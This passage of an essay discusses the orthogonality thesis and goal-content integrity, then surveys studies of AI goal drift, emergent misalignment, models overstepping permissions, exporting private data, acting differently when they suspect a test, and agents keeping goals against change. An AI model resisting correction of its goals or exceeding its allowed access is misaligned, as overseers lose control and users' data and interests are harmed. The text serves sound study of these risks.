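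One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is good, and that this belief would move it to act well. David Hume held that beliefs can't motivate anyone without some desire. If he was right, the objection fails. Bostrom thinks his thesis survives even if Hume was wrong, because an agent might have a desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs.

Bostrom also considers a man imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at planning, and therefore intelligent in Bostrom's sense, even if he lacks something that full rationality requires.

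This narrow definition makes the thesis easier to defend, but the thesis then doesn't apply to "intelligence" in the sense that includes insight into what is worth wanting. Bostrom chose the narrow definition because he wanted to predict what powerful systems would do, and a system without that insight might still change the world a great deal.

Bostrom's best-known example is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might harm people without hating them, because they could be in the way as it gathered energy, raw materials and better technology, which help with almost any goal. Even a modest goal could have this effect. An AI that wanted only 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to recount them, because each count would make it slightly more certain that it had succeeded. He adds that this would happen only if the AI could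 acquire the extra resources without giving up anything that mattered to it.

### Why an agent would protect its goal

An agent with a goal for the future usually has a reason to keep that goal, because it is more likely to achieve the goal if it goes on trying. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems. It has to judge the switch by the goal it has now, and it might estimate the results as follows:

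keep the present goal: 1,000,000 paperclips

switch to preserving ecosystems: 1,000 paperclips

The agent will therefore keep its goal, no matter how much switching would help ecosystems. People sometimes reason similarly. Most parents would refuse a pill that made them stop caring about their children, even if they knew they would feel content afterwards.

The argument covers only final goals. An intelligent agent will often change its intermediate goals as it learns, just as a driver changes route after hearing that a road is closed. Bostrom suggests that for software, which can copy itself and move between machines, keeping the same final goal may matter more than preserving any particular body.

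If this is right, keeping one's values follows from effective action, and the definition of intelligence doesn't have to mention it. The forest example led to a similar conclusion, but it relied on a reward for keeping the forest going. Goal-content integrity applies even without such a reward: the paperclip maximiser's goal doesn't include its own preservation, but the agent protects it as a means to more paperclips.

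However, an agent with a reason to protect its goal may be unable to do so. For example, a forest-management system that has a 5% chance of losing its goal at each yearly retraining may have no way to prevent this. The argument also assumes that the agent compares plans by their effects on a definite goal. A system that mostly responds to its latest instructions might have no reason to protect a goal, and whether present AI systems resemble Bostrom's agents has to be tested by experiment.

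Another problem with using goal-content integrity in place of the value-sustaining definition is that it protects whatever goal the agent has. If the water company's system had come to want cheap electricity for its own sake, it would have had a reason to stop the company from making it care about the water again.

### When an agent would change its goal

Bostrom lists several situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals. It might make keeping promises a final goal so that others would trust it in a deal. It might change its goals to please other agents who care what those goals are. It might also have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.

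The last exception involves the resources needed to store a utility function. Suppose part of an agent's utility function covers what to do in an ice age. Storing that part lowers the agent's utility by 10 units, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will ever matter, in which case it would be worth 1,000 units.

expected benefit = 0.001 × 1,000 = 1

The agent does better by deleting it.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) describes a more dramatic case in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. A more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If the maximiser obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of Sweden's highest mountain. The maximiser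 gives up its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

In each of these cases, the change serves the agent's present goals. Humans fit this pattern less well. Some people who don't much like children decide to have one, expecting to come to love their own child for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that they may already want to become the kind of person who loves a child. He also thinks people often let their values drift because they don't know exactly what those values are. This is a significant concession, because the case for goal-content integrity is clearest for an agent that knows exactly what it values.

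### Müller and Cannon's objection

Many arguments that AI threatens human survival rely on the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set out the standard version like this:

1. AI could realistically become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

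They accept both premises under suitable interpretations, but object that the argument is invalid because "intelligence" means something different in each. In the claim about losing control, it means *general intelligence*, the kind people have, but more of it. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them. In the orthogonality thesis, it means *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal.

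Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. They doubt that the orthogonality thesis holds if the word means general intelligence. They argue that a person brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could think about this goal and drop it, and they see no reason why a superintelligent machine couldn't do the same.

If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt that humans would lose control. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any human, but they only process information about the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to take into account that its electricity supply and its opponent's psychology also affect its chances of winning. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem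 is as the battle changes and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that can widen its view like this wouldn't also consider whether its goal is worth pursuing.

Müller and Cannon give the example of a vastly improved Go program. People who fear AI suppose that the program could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet they apparently suppose that it could never work out that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to allow the program the first kind of reasoning but not the second.

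Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument that AI could cause human extinction. The first is to say that no goal is better than any other, so the machine has no better goal to discover. They reply that human extinction would then be bad only by some people's standards, and that people who warn about AI don't usually claim this. The second is to say that the machine might see what is right but lack any motivation to do it. They accept that this is possible but think it needs its own argument. They still think a system with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

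### Which step is in dispute?

Häggström replies that the Go program could think every thought on Müller and Cannon's list. He distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence makes some conclusions harder to reach, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", it is false that something else is better than winning. If "better" means "causes less suffering", the program can agree that sparing humanity is better and still not care.

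Häggström argues that a superintelligent agent might sometimes reflect on its final goals but would rarely revise them, because it could only judge other goals by its present one. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't look beyond paperclips and recognise a worthier goal. Häggström answered that the final goal of an agent that did so would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not simply to make paperclips.

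Häggström admits that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal of that kind. The assumption would fail if what he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order" were true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent who knows them will act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström is sceptical of them but doesn't rule them out, so he treats them as a reason to lower the estimated risk, not to dismiss it. Even a machine that acted on the true morality might not spare us. If morality required maximizing pleasure, the machine might replace human beings with matter arranged to feel more of it.

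Both sides therefore agree that a superintelligent machine could think about ethics, but they disagree about whether doing so would lead it to adopt better goals. Müller and Cannon's evidence is that people sometimes revise their goals after reflection. But people have many aims and can judge one by the others. A banker who gives up a career for family already cared about family. We can learn little from such cases about an agent with only one aim, though they may be relevant to an agent with several.

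Häggström is more convincing about equivocation. To escape human control, a machine needs the planning abilities that help it reach its goal, but it doesn't need every human ability or a habit of revising its ends. This distinction isn't arbitrary, because a Go program can improve its chances of winning by thinking about its electricity supply, but not by abandoning Go for something nobler. But Müller and Cannon are right that showing a single-minded agent would keep its goal doesn't show that anyone will build one.

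### Mitchell, Russell and one word

Mitchell would not accept the paperclip maximiser as an example of great intelligence. In her debate with Russell, she objected that a machine that used up the universe's energy on a trivial task would lack common sense. Russell argued for the motion that the quest for true AI is among the great existential risks of our time, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021).

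Russell's answer relied partly on the orthogonality thesis. He added that nobody knows how to write down everything people care about in one objective. According to a summary by the Computing Community Consortium, he compared AI with a fixed objective to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, then found that this included his food and his family. Such an AI gives no weight to anything outside its objective.

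Much of this dispute is about the word "intelligent." *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* proposes dropping the word and describing its two senses separately. We can call Russell's sense steering ability and Mitchell's helpfulness. Mitchell could then say that the machine in her example has enormous steering ability and no helpfulness, and Russell could agree. The machine would use the same amount of energy whether or not we called it intelligent.

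Even with separate words for steering ability and helpfulness, people can still disagree about whether anyone could build a machine with a lot of the first and little of the second. Mitchell's remark about common sense works better as a prediction than as a definition. A machine that badly misunderstood people would have trouble outwitting them, so one that could take control would probably know what they meant by their instructions. But a con artist can understand people without wanting to help them, so Mitchell's prediction needs some reason to expect that a machine that understood people would also want to help them.

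They also disagreed about timing. Mitchell said that superintelligence was far off, because seven decades of work had shown that "AI research is so much harder than we thought". She considered surveillance and biased or untrustworthy systems more pressing. Her forecast looks much weaker now that AI systems have settled long-standing mathematical conjectures. But that progress is evidence about steering ability, and doesn't show whether helpfulness comes with it.

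### Can an intelligent agent have only one goal?

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) argues that understanding and values occur together, at least in language models. Like Thompson and Bruiger, he traces values to a living thing's need to maintain itself. Evolution has given organisms many internal checks that stand in for natural selection. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Pain, fear and social norms are other checks. Each responds to a different aspect of the situation, and nothing combines them into a single utility function.

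These checks also direct attention. An animal doesn't build a neutral model of everything around it and then decide what matters, because its values have already picked out the food and the predators. Heylighen thinks an agent with one overriding goal would lose this help and face what AI researchers call the frame problem, the impossibility of examining everything that might turn out to be relevant. Even in chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, the number of possible sequences is

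30^60 ≈ 4 × 10^88

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world is far worse. A paperclip maximiser that wanted to remove all obstacles would have to deal with hurricanes, termites and burrowing rodents as well as people. Replacing wood with metal would stop the termites but bring rust, and replacing metal with concrete would bring concrete rot. Heylighen concludes that no agent could ever finish the task.

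Heylighen argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. They learn from human writing what is likely to come next in a given context, and because that writing reflects the values of the people who wrote it, the models learn those values too. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will very probably choose words such as "morally wrong". He says a model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production would never suggest human flesh as a raw material.

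The size of the search is a poor argument against single goals. A chess program's only goal is to win, yet it beats every human without examining 10^88 sequences, because it can estimate which positions are promising. Heylighen accepts that rules of thumb reduce the search but says they tend to work only for one type of problem. This is less of an obstacle for a system that has learned from a vast range of human writing, because it has shortcuts for many types of problem, and someone could use them for a bad purpose.

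In his own paper, Heylighen worries that terrorists and hackers will ask language models for help, and that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss. He recommends training models to refuse such requests, but admits that users can sometimes get around this training. Developers would not need these precautions if a model's knowledge were inseparable from good values.

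He also argues that AI systems won't try to dominate people, because developers select them for usefulness, whereas evolution selected animals that competed for resources. He says a human-like ability to reason doesn't imply a human-like desire for power. This is sensible, but it relies on the separation between intelligence and motives that he rejects elsewhere in the paper.

His most interesting claim is that forcing a model to serve one goal would make it less flexible and creative, and so worse even at achieving that goal. This may be true, and would be a reason to expect few highly capable paperclip maximisers. But an agent with several values can still have bad ones. A warlord who wants wealth, revenge and safety for his sons can adapt his plans as circumstances change.

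### Does selection favour some values?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 forum post, argues from competition instead. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it, but disputes the further assumption that trivial goals are likely when AI systems improve themselves and compete. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, another forum post, similarly criticises people for defending the claim about what is possible and then writing as if intelligence and motivation were almost unrelated in practice.

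According to the post on selection, a paperclip maximiser has to keep translating "paperclip", a human-scale idea, into the new concepts it acquires as its understanding of physics improves. It also has to resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive. A rival that values intelligence and capability for their own sake avoids this extra effort, so over time such rivals should win. As evidence that simple drives don't stay simple in intelligent beings, the post cites the human urges to explore and gain status, which have led to rockets and abstract mathematics.

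The length of the competition matters a lot. Suppose the rival and the paperclip maximiser start with equal resources, and the rival's grow by 10% in each round while the paperclip maximiser's grow by 9%.

after 10 rounds: (1.10 / 1.09)^10 ≈ 1.1

after 500 rounds: (1.10 / 1.09)^500 ≈ 96

The rival is barely ahead of the paperclip maximiser after ten rounds but has 96 times as much after 500. If the paperclip maximiser gains control of everything in round ten, perhaps through luck, the contest ends before the rival's lead can grow. The post acknowledges this as the strongest objection and replies that staying in control would take continual, difficult thought. That is true, but a paperclip maximiser could do that thinking for the sake of paperclips. It could also delay making paperclips and invest everything in growth, which would reduce its disadvantage.

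One reader objected that ants are very successful without being clever, so a world in which agents copy themselves quickly and with few resources might favour vast numbers of simple ones. The post's author replied that ants aren't competing with us to control the future, and that we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt. This reply works for a struggle between ants and people, but it doesn't show that selection always favours intelligence.

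Other readers argued about whether new concepts change values at all. Physics students who learn quantum mechanics have to rethink what the world consists of, but seldom change their taste in art. People who gain or lose a belief in God, however, often change their goals. These cases suggest that a better understanding of the world sometimes changes values, but they don't show that it changes them in any particular direction.

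Even if the selection argument succeeds, it gives no reason to expect good values. It implies that the winners will increasingly pursue intelligence itself, and such a superintelligence might be, in the post's words, "utterly indifferent to whether we survive". The rarity of a goal also wouldn't show that pursuing it is unintelligent, just as the rarity of child grandmasters doesn't show that they play chess badly. To show that bad values are unintelligent, one would have to establish something like the Moral Realism Tall Order, or build good ends into the concept of intelligence, as Aristotle did with practical wisdom but not with cleverness.

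Rarity matters more to people who build or buy a system, since they need to know which goals it is likely to end up with. Häggström describes a possibility, which the researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested to him, that lies between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. As an AI revises its goals, those goals might settle at one of a limited number of end points, some much better for people than others. Designers would then have to find those end points and start the system near a good one.

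## Do today's AI systems keep their values over time?

Bostrom gave reasons to expect that an agent would protect its goal, but only experiments can show whether existing AI systems do. Researchers can't observe a value directly, but they can record what a model says it prefers, what it picks when offered a choice, and what it does over a long run. These can disagree. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) found that language models under repeated pressure could still recite the limits in a brief while their proposals broke them. If the water company had asked its system in week five whether safe water came first, a correct answer would have been little evidence that the system was still acting on that priority.

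A model's values can also last in one respect but not another. The model might keep its goal through a long task, show the same priorities in different settings, or keep its values when its developer trains it further. The water system could have failed in any of these ways, and testing for each failure requires a different experiment.

### Goal drift during a task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which contains a model's standing instructions, told each one either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. News articles and emails then argued for the other goal, though none of them told the model to switch. The drift score compares the share of the budget that went into suitable stocks with and without this pressure. If the pressure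 lowers the share from 80% to 60%, then

drift = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2

When the prompt only stated the goal, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions. Drift almost disappeared when the prompt added that this was the model's only goal and that it should ignore the other. The models may therefore have interpreted the shorter prompt as an employee would, since a fund manager who gets many emails from unhappy clients has some reason to think that priorities have changed.

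In a harder test, the models had to pursue profit temporarily before returning to the goal of cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even when the first phase had lasted 64 trading quarters. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of 16 quarters. Most models were better at not buying more of the wrong stocks than at selling the ones they already held.

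To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single meaningless message of the same length, and most of the drift went away. When they filled the first phase with examples of the model replying in gibberish, drift increased with the number of examples. They concluded that models tend to copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, which would make this kind of drift more like a habit than a change in values. They call the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

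In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and found almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the original goal. This fits the idea of habit, since the models that went wrong were continuing a record another model had begun.

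Habit can also make a model keep a goal for too long. In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one. They should have switched, because the people entitled to change the goal had changed it. Their persistence would count in their favour if intelligence meant only keeping the same goal.

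The same group also simulated an emergency room in which the model's instructions were to see insured patients first. Each critical patient had a 20% chance of dying at every step, which partly created the pressure to depart from this goal. A model that moved the sickest patients to the front would have scored badly for goal drift, though many people would think its values were better than those in its instructions. Drift scores measure departure from an assigned goal, so they don't show whether the departure was an improvement. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes distinguishing drift from acceptable adaptation as an open problem.

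### When instructions conflict with trained values

Tendencies from a model's training can also compete with a goal in its prompt. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested AI coding agents on a series of 12 requests, with a standing rule that favoured one value over another. Comments in the code contained arguments against the rule. When the rule told GPT-5 mini to skip a security check for speed, the model obeyed at first but was breaking the rule in every run by the ninth request. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, the model hardly drifted.

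GPT-5 mini abandoned the value in its instructions because it kept one from its training. Whether this counts as stability depends on whose values the system is supposed to sustain. Trained values can also give way under pressure. Grok Code Fast 1 was under a rule to protect users' privacy, but it sometimes exported their personal data after reading comments about how useful that would be. The tests used small programs and forced a choice between two options, so they don't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary work.

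Often nobody writes the important value down. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) simulated a small Hong Kong investment firm whose AI agent had to email quarterly reports to clients. Only 14 of the 415 people in the firm's records were eligible, mainly because the others were not professional investors or had not agreed to marketing. Over a simulated day, a manager sent six increasingly impatient messages asking for more recipients, and any question the agent asked received an evasive reply.

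When the system prompt listed the conditions for eligibility, the agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs. When the prompt said only that the agent helped with client communications and reporting, it emailed ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs, though the law was the same. In the worst run, it wrote to 220 people. Much of what looks like a failure to keep a purpose may therefore happen because nobody stated the purpose, though a careful employee would probably have known to check for consent.

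Even with the conditions in the prompt, the agent searched for ineligible people in all 15 runs, then usually decided not to email them. An inspector who checked only the sent emails would have missed how close it came to emailing ineligible people.

### Runs that last for days

These tasks are short compared with the water system's month. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. A run can exceed 20 million tokens (words and word fragments). Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes falls into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovers. The meltdowns don't clearly coincide with the model running out of room for its records. They look more like sudden collapses than gradual drift, so a model's average profit wouldn't reliably show whether it is safe to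 leave alone.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran simulated towns for 15 days, in which AI agents held jobs, made friends and enemies, and voted on rules. Four towns each used a single company's model, and a fifth mixed them. All the towns started from the same conditions, but some developed stable government and at least one lost its whole population. Agents also behaved differently in the mixed town than among copies of themselves. There was only one town of each kind, so chance could explain some of these differences, and the researchers work for the company that built the simulation. The results still give a reason to doubt that testing a model alone will show how it behaves among other agents.

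A measure of individual drift can miss changes in a group's overall mix of values. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave simulated people values from survey data and let them talk to one another. By the stricter of two measures, only 1.9% of the people simulated by GPT-4o changed their position after their first two conversations, compared with 6.4% for a small model, Gemma-4-E4B. But the overall mix could end up different from the one the researchers had assigned.

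### Do models show the same values in different settings?

Suppose a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain the options, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant that has learned what the patient cares about will recommend a specialist who explains things well, while one that has learned only the surface pattern will recommend any family doctor. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests for this difference. The test gives a model up to 40 choices in which a user always prefers, for example, the option that combines justice with formal language. The model then has to predict whether the user would choose justice with informal language or a different value with formal language.

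Nine models predicted the choice that matched the deeper value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to go by the deeper value raised the figure to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

The examples fit both explanations equally well, so a model that follows the language style isn't making a logical mistake. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the deeper value isn't always reasonable. The test also concerns a user's values, and a model could misread those without losing its own. But the test is still relevant to whether a system can apply someone's values in new conditions. If the water system had learned "safe water" only as a certain level of chlorine, it would fail when a different contaminant appeared.

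*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models' own priorities. Each of its 4,335 tasks contains an unstated conflict between two values, and 14 models were scored on what they did. The models' priorities were surprisingly similar to one another. But the same model could rank values differently when it acted than when it answered multiple-choice questions, and its priorities also shifted with the software that connected it to its tools. This could mean that a model's values depend on the setting, or that the two formats don't measure the same thing, which is the problem of measurement invariance again.

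The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 show how poorly one test of a model's values can predict the results of another. In Dong and colleagues' tests, privacy came last or second to last in one set of everyday values for all 14 models, including Haiku 4.5. Yet in Saebo and colleagues' programming tests, Haiku 4.5 broke its instructions in order to protect users' privacy. The results are compatible, since the model might rank privacy below family loyalty but above the usefulness of data.

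### Coherent preferences

If a model has values, its choices should be consistent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of possible events from a list of 500, which included getting a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. More capable models made more consistent choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A single utility function also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

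Larger models were also less favourable towards futures in which their own preferences had reversed, as goal-content integrity would predict. Mazeika and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) think these tests were too easy, because a utility function can often fit a fixed set of choices. So they varied the options. If a model would rather save ten people than a forest, it should be at least as willing to save a hundred people over the forest. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if it never became less likely to choose an outcome as that outcome improved.

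On average, models passed 59.5% of the time. Larger models weren't always more coherent: GPT-5.4 passed 41% of the time without step-by-step reasoning and 59% with it, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54% and 74%.

The standard is strict, though. Each comparison has six steps from one version to the next, and one small dip means failure. If dips occur independently, a model that avoids one 92% of the time at each step will pass only

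0.92^6 ≈ 0.61

or 61% of comparisons. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time. The results of Ajayi and colleagues are stronger evidence against the claim that coherence comes with scale than against the claim that models have preferences.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether these preferences affect the quality of models' work. They confirmed that seven models ranked outcomes consistently. Then they told each model that if its essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome it had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the writing for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance. When told to try hard, the models produced writing that the judges preferred 77% of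 the time, so they did have room to improve.

A model might write equally well for either cause because it tries to satisfy the user whatever the prize, or because it doesn't believe in the sponsor. But when the prize was plainly harmful, the writing got worse. Some values therefore affect a model's work, but the outcomes it picks in a questionnaire don't reliably show which ones. Even if a model's preferences are consistent with one another today, its next update could change them.

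### Changes through further training

After a language model's initial training, its developer adjusts its behaviour in a stage called post-training. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the values that models expressed during this stage. Different training algorithms led to different values even when the data about people's preferences stayed the same. A developer therefore can't predict a model's values from that data alone.

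Later training can also have effects far beyond its subject. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a small, specialised set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on insecure computer code could make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a large model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to about 41%.

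One explanation is that the model already contains a bad character that narrow training brings out. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity that seems to correspond to such a character. When the experimenters blocked the pattern during fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model without bad training produced misaligned answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped predict which questions it would later answer badly.

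The effect occurs in models of many kinds and sizes, but its extent is uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't distinguish bad values from a general loss of ability. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's good behaviour depends on one well-protected goal.

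Some models have acted to preserve their existing values during training, as Arike and colleagues note, while others give values up readily. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), programming agents started with written values such as openness or conservation, and in some runs could edit them as they worked. The revised statements became longer and more specific to the task, and the gap between the best-performing and worst-performing values shrank. These agents treated their values as tools for getting a better result, but the values were only text an experimenter had supplied, so the agents may never have held them as final goals.

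### Does stability rise with capability?

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable AI systems keep their values better. If they always did, a definition of intelligence based on sustaining values would rank AI systems in much the same order as one based on effective action in novel situations.

In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models tasks they could complete using only the access they were permitted, along with a shortcut that went beyond it. For example, a model with all the information it needed to write an email could also search a manager's mailbox. The most capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped least, in 3% of runs, but it completed only 27% of its tasks, so its low rate may partly reflect how little it did.

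Counting only tasks that a model completed within its limits can reverse a ranking:

| Model | Tasks completed | Runs that overstepped | Completed within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 57% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 17% | 53% |

The way Cao and colleagues selected tasks may have exaggerated the link between capability and overstepping. They tried each task on two of the 13 models and kept it only if at least two of eight runs overstepped. One of those models, Llama 3.3 70B, seldom overstepped, so the filter probably favoured tasks on which the other, more capable model did. That model later had the highest overstepping rate of all 13. Most of the overstepping involved collecting unnecessary data early in the task, so the models often ignored a limit from the start rather than keeping to it and drifting later.

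*ScopeBench* (2026), a similar test of eight models, found no consistent link. Claude Opus 4.8 was both more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and much better at staying within its limits, but other highly capable models varied widely. The studies that compare models of different ability give these results:

| Study | What the models had to do | Were more capable models better? |
|---|---|---|
| Arike and colleagues; Menon and colleagues | Keep an assigned goal under pressure | Mostly |
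| Mazeika and colleagues | Choose without contradicting themselves | Yes |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Respond consistently as an option improves | No clear pattern |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Infer a user's deeper values | Slightly worse |
| Cao and colleagues | Stay within their permissions | Worse |
| *ScopeBench* | Stay within their permissions | No clear pattern |

Capability seems to help most when the goal is explicit and the model only has to remember it and resist distraction, and less when the model has to infer what someone values or pass up a useful shortcut. This reading is tentative because the studies used different models and measured different things. But the results do show that capability alone is not enough reason to trust a system to keep its values.

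### Models that suspect a test

Models often suspect that they are being tested, which limits what any of these experiments can show. Simulations contain clues, such as the email addresses in Voroshilov's firm, which all ended in ".invalid", as no real client's address does. Suppose a model follows its instructions 99% of the time when it suspects a test and 80% of the time when it doesn't, and that it suspects a test in 90% of tests but only 10% of real jobs. It would then follow its instructions about 97% of the time in tests but only about 82% of the time in real jobs.

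in tests: 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.80 ≈ 97%

in real jobs: 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.80 ≈ 82%

More tests of the same kind would make the 97% figure more precise but no closer to 82%. Tests could also make a model look worse than it is in real use, if it takes more risks because it thinks nobody will get hurt. Researchers can study records of real work or make simulations more realistic, though a model that is good at finding patterns may also be able to recognize a simulation.

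### Could digital systems preserve values for millions of years?

The values of today's AI models can shift within a day's work or after a little retraining, but digital systems might eventually preserve values far longer than any human institution has. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to do everything a person can would make it technically possible to preserve values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, though it doesn't argue that anyone will do so.

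The argument is that a digital system could preserve values more reliably than churches and governments, which pass theirs on through people, who die, misremember and have wishes of their own. The system could store a detailed description of its values in many places and use error correction to repair damaged copies. It could also store whole artificial minds that know how to apply those values to new cases. These minds could do all of an institution's work, so it wouldn't depend on each new generation of staff to share its aims. If the institution also had unchallenged military and economic power, it could defend itself against rivals and rebuild after disasters.

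Preserving a description doesn't guarantee that a working system will go on following it. Forethought acknowledges that an AI has to keep learning, and that learning might change its values if they are spread across many habits and intuitions, as people's are. As a safeguard, it suggests that before an important decision the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind, tell it only what it needs to know and ask for its judgement. The institution could also regularly reset the systems that do routine work, and put a question to many copies with slightly different experiences and follow the majority. If each of 11 copies has an independent 10% chance of having drifted to the wrong answer, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 0.03%.

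That figure depends on the copies going wrong independently. But copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so an argument that misleads one may mislead them all. Resetting a model to an earlier version is more dependable, and developers can already do it. However, somebody has to notice that a reset is needed, and the restored copy has to learn about the current situation before it can judge what to do. The institution may reintroduce whatever caused the drift when it explains that situation to the copy.

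Forethought also describes an extreme option, in which the institution bans any reasoning that might change its values, including most progress in philosophy. This would make the values last, but the institution could no longer find out if they were mistaken. It would resemble a forest manager who keeps demanding 3,000 tonnes of pine after the beetles have killed the trees.

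## Which definition suits artificial systems best?

Few people would call an institution intelligent for preserving its values by banning all reasoning about them. The three definitions also give conflicting results for other systems, and people who make claims about real ones often don't say which definition they mean. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

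### Six systems, three definitions

The systems in the table are imaginary. The agent that loses its purpose resembles the water company's agent. The harmful agent runs a fraud for years and adapts whenever the banks change their checks. The weak assistant reminds a patient to take medicine and calls a nurse for anything it can't handle. The last column is based on the users' values unless otherwise noted, and a system gets no credit there for staying constant if it can't cope with change.

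| System | Psychometric | Action-based | Value-sustaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No score | Very low | Very low |
| Chess engine | No score on most tests | Low, because it only plays chess | Low |
| Chatbot with top test scores | Very high | Unknown without tests in new situations | Unknown without long tests |
| Capable agent that loses its purpose | High | High on short tasks, lower on long ones | Low |
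| Capable agent with steady, harmful values | High | High | High by its own values, low by its victims' |
| Weak but steady assistant | Low | Low | Fairly high |

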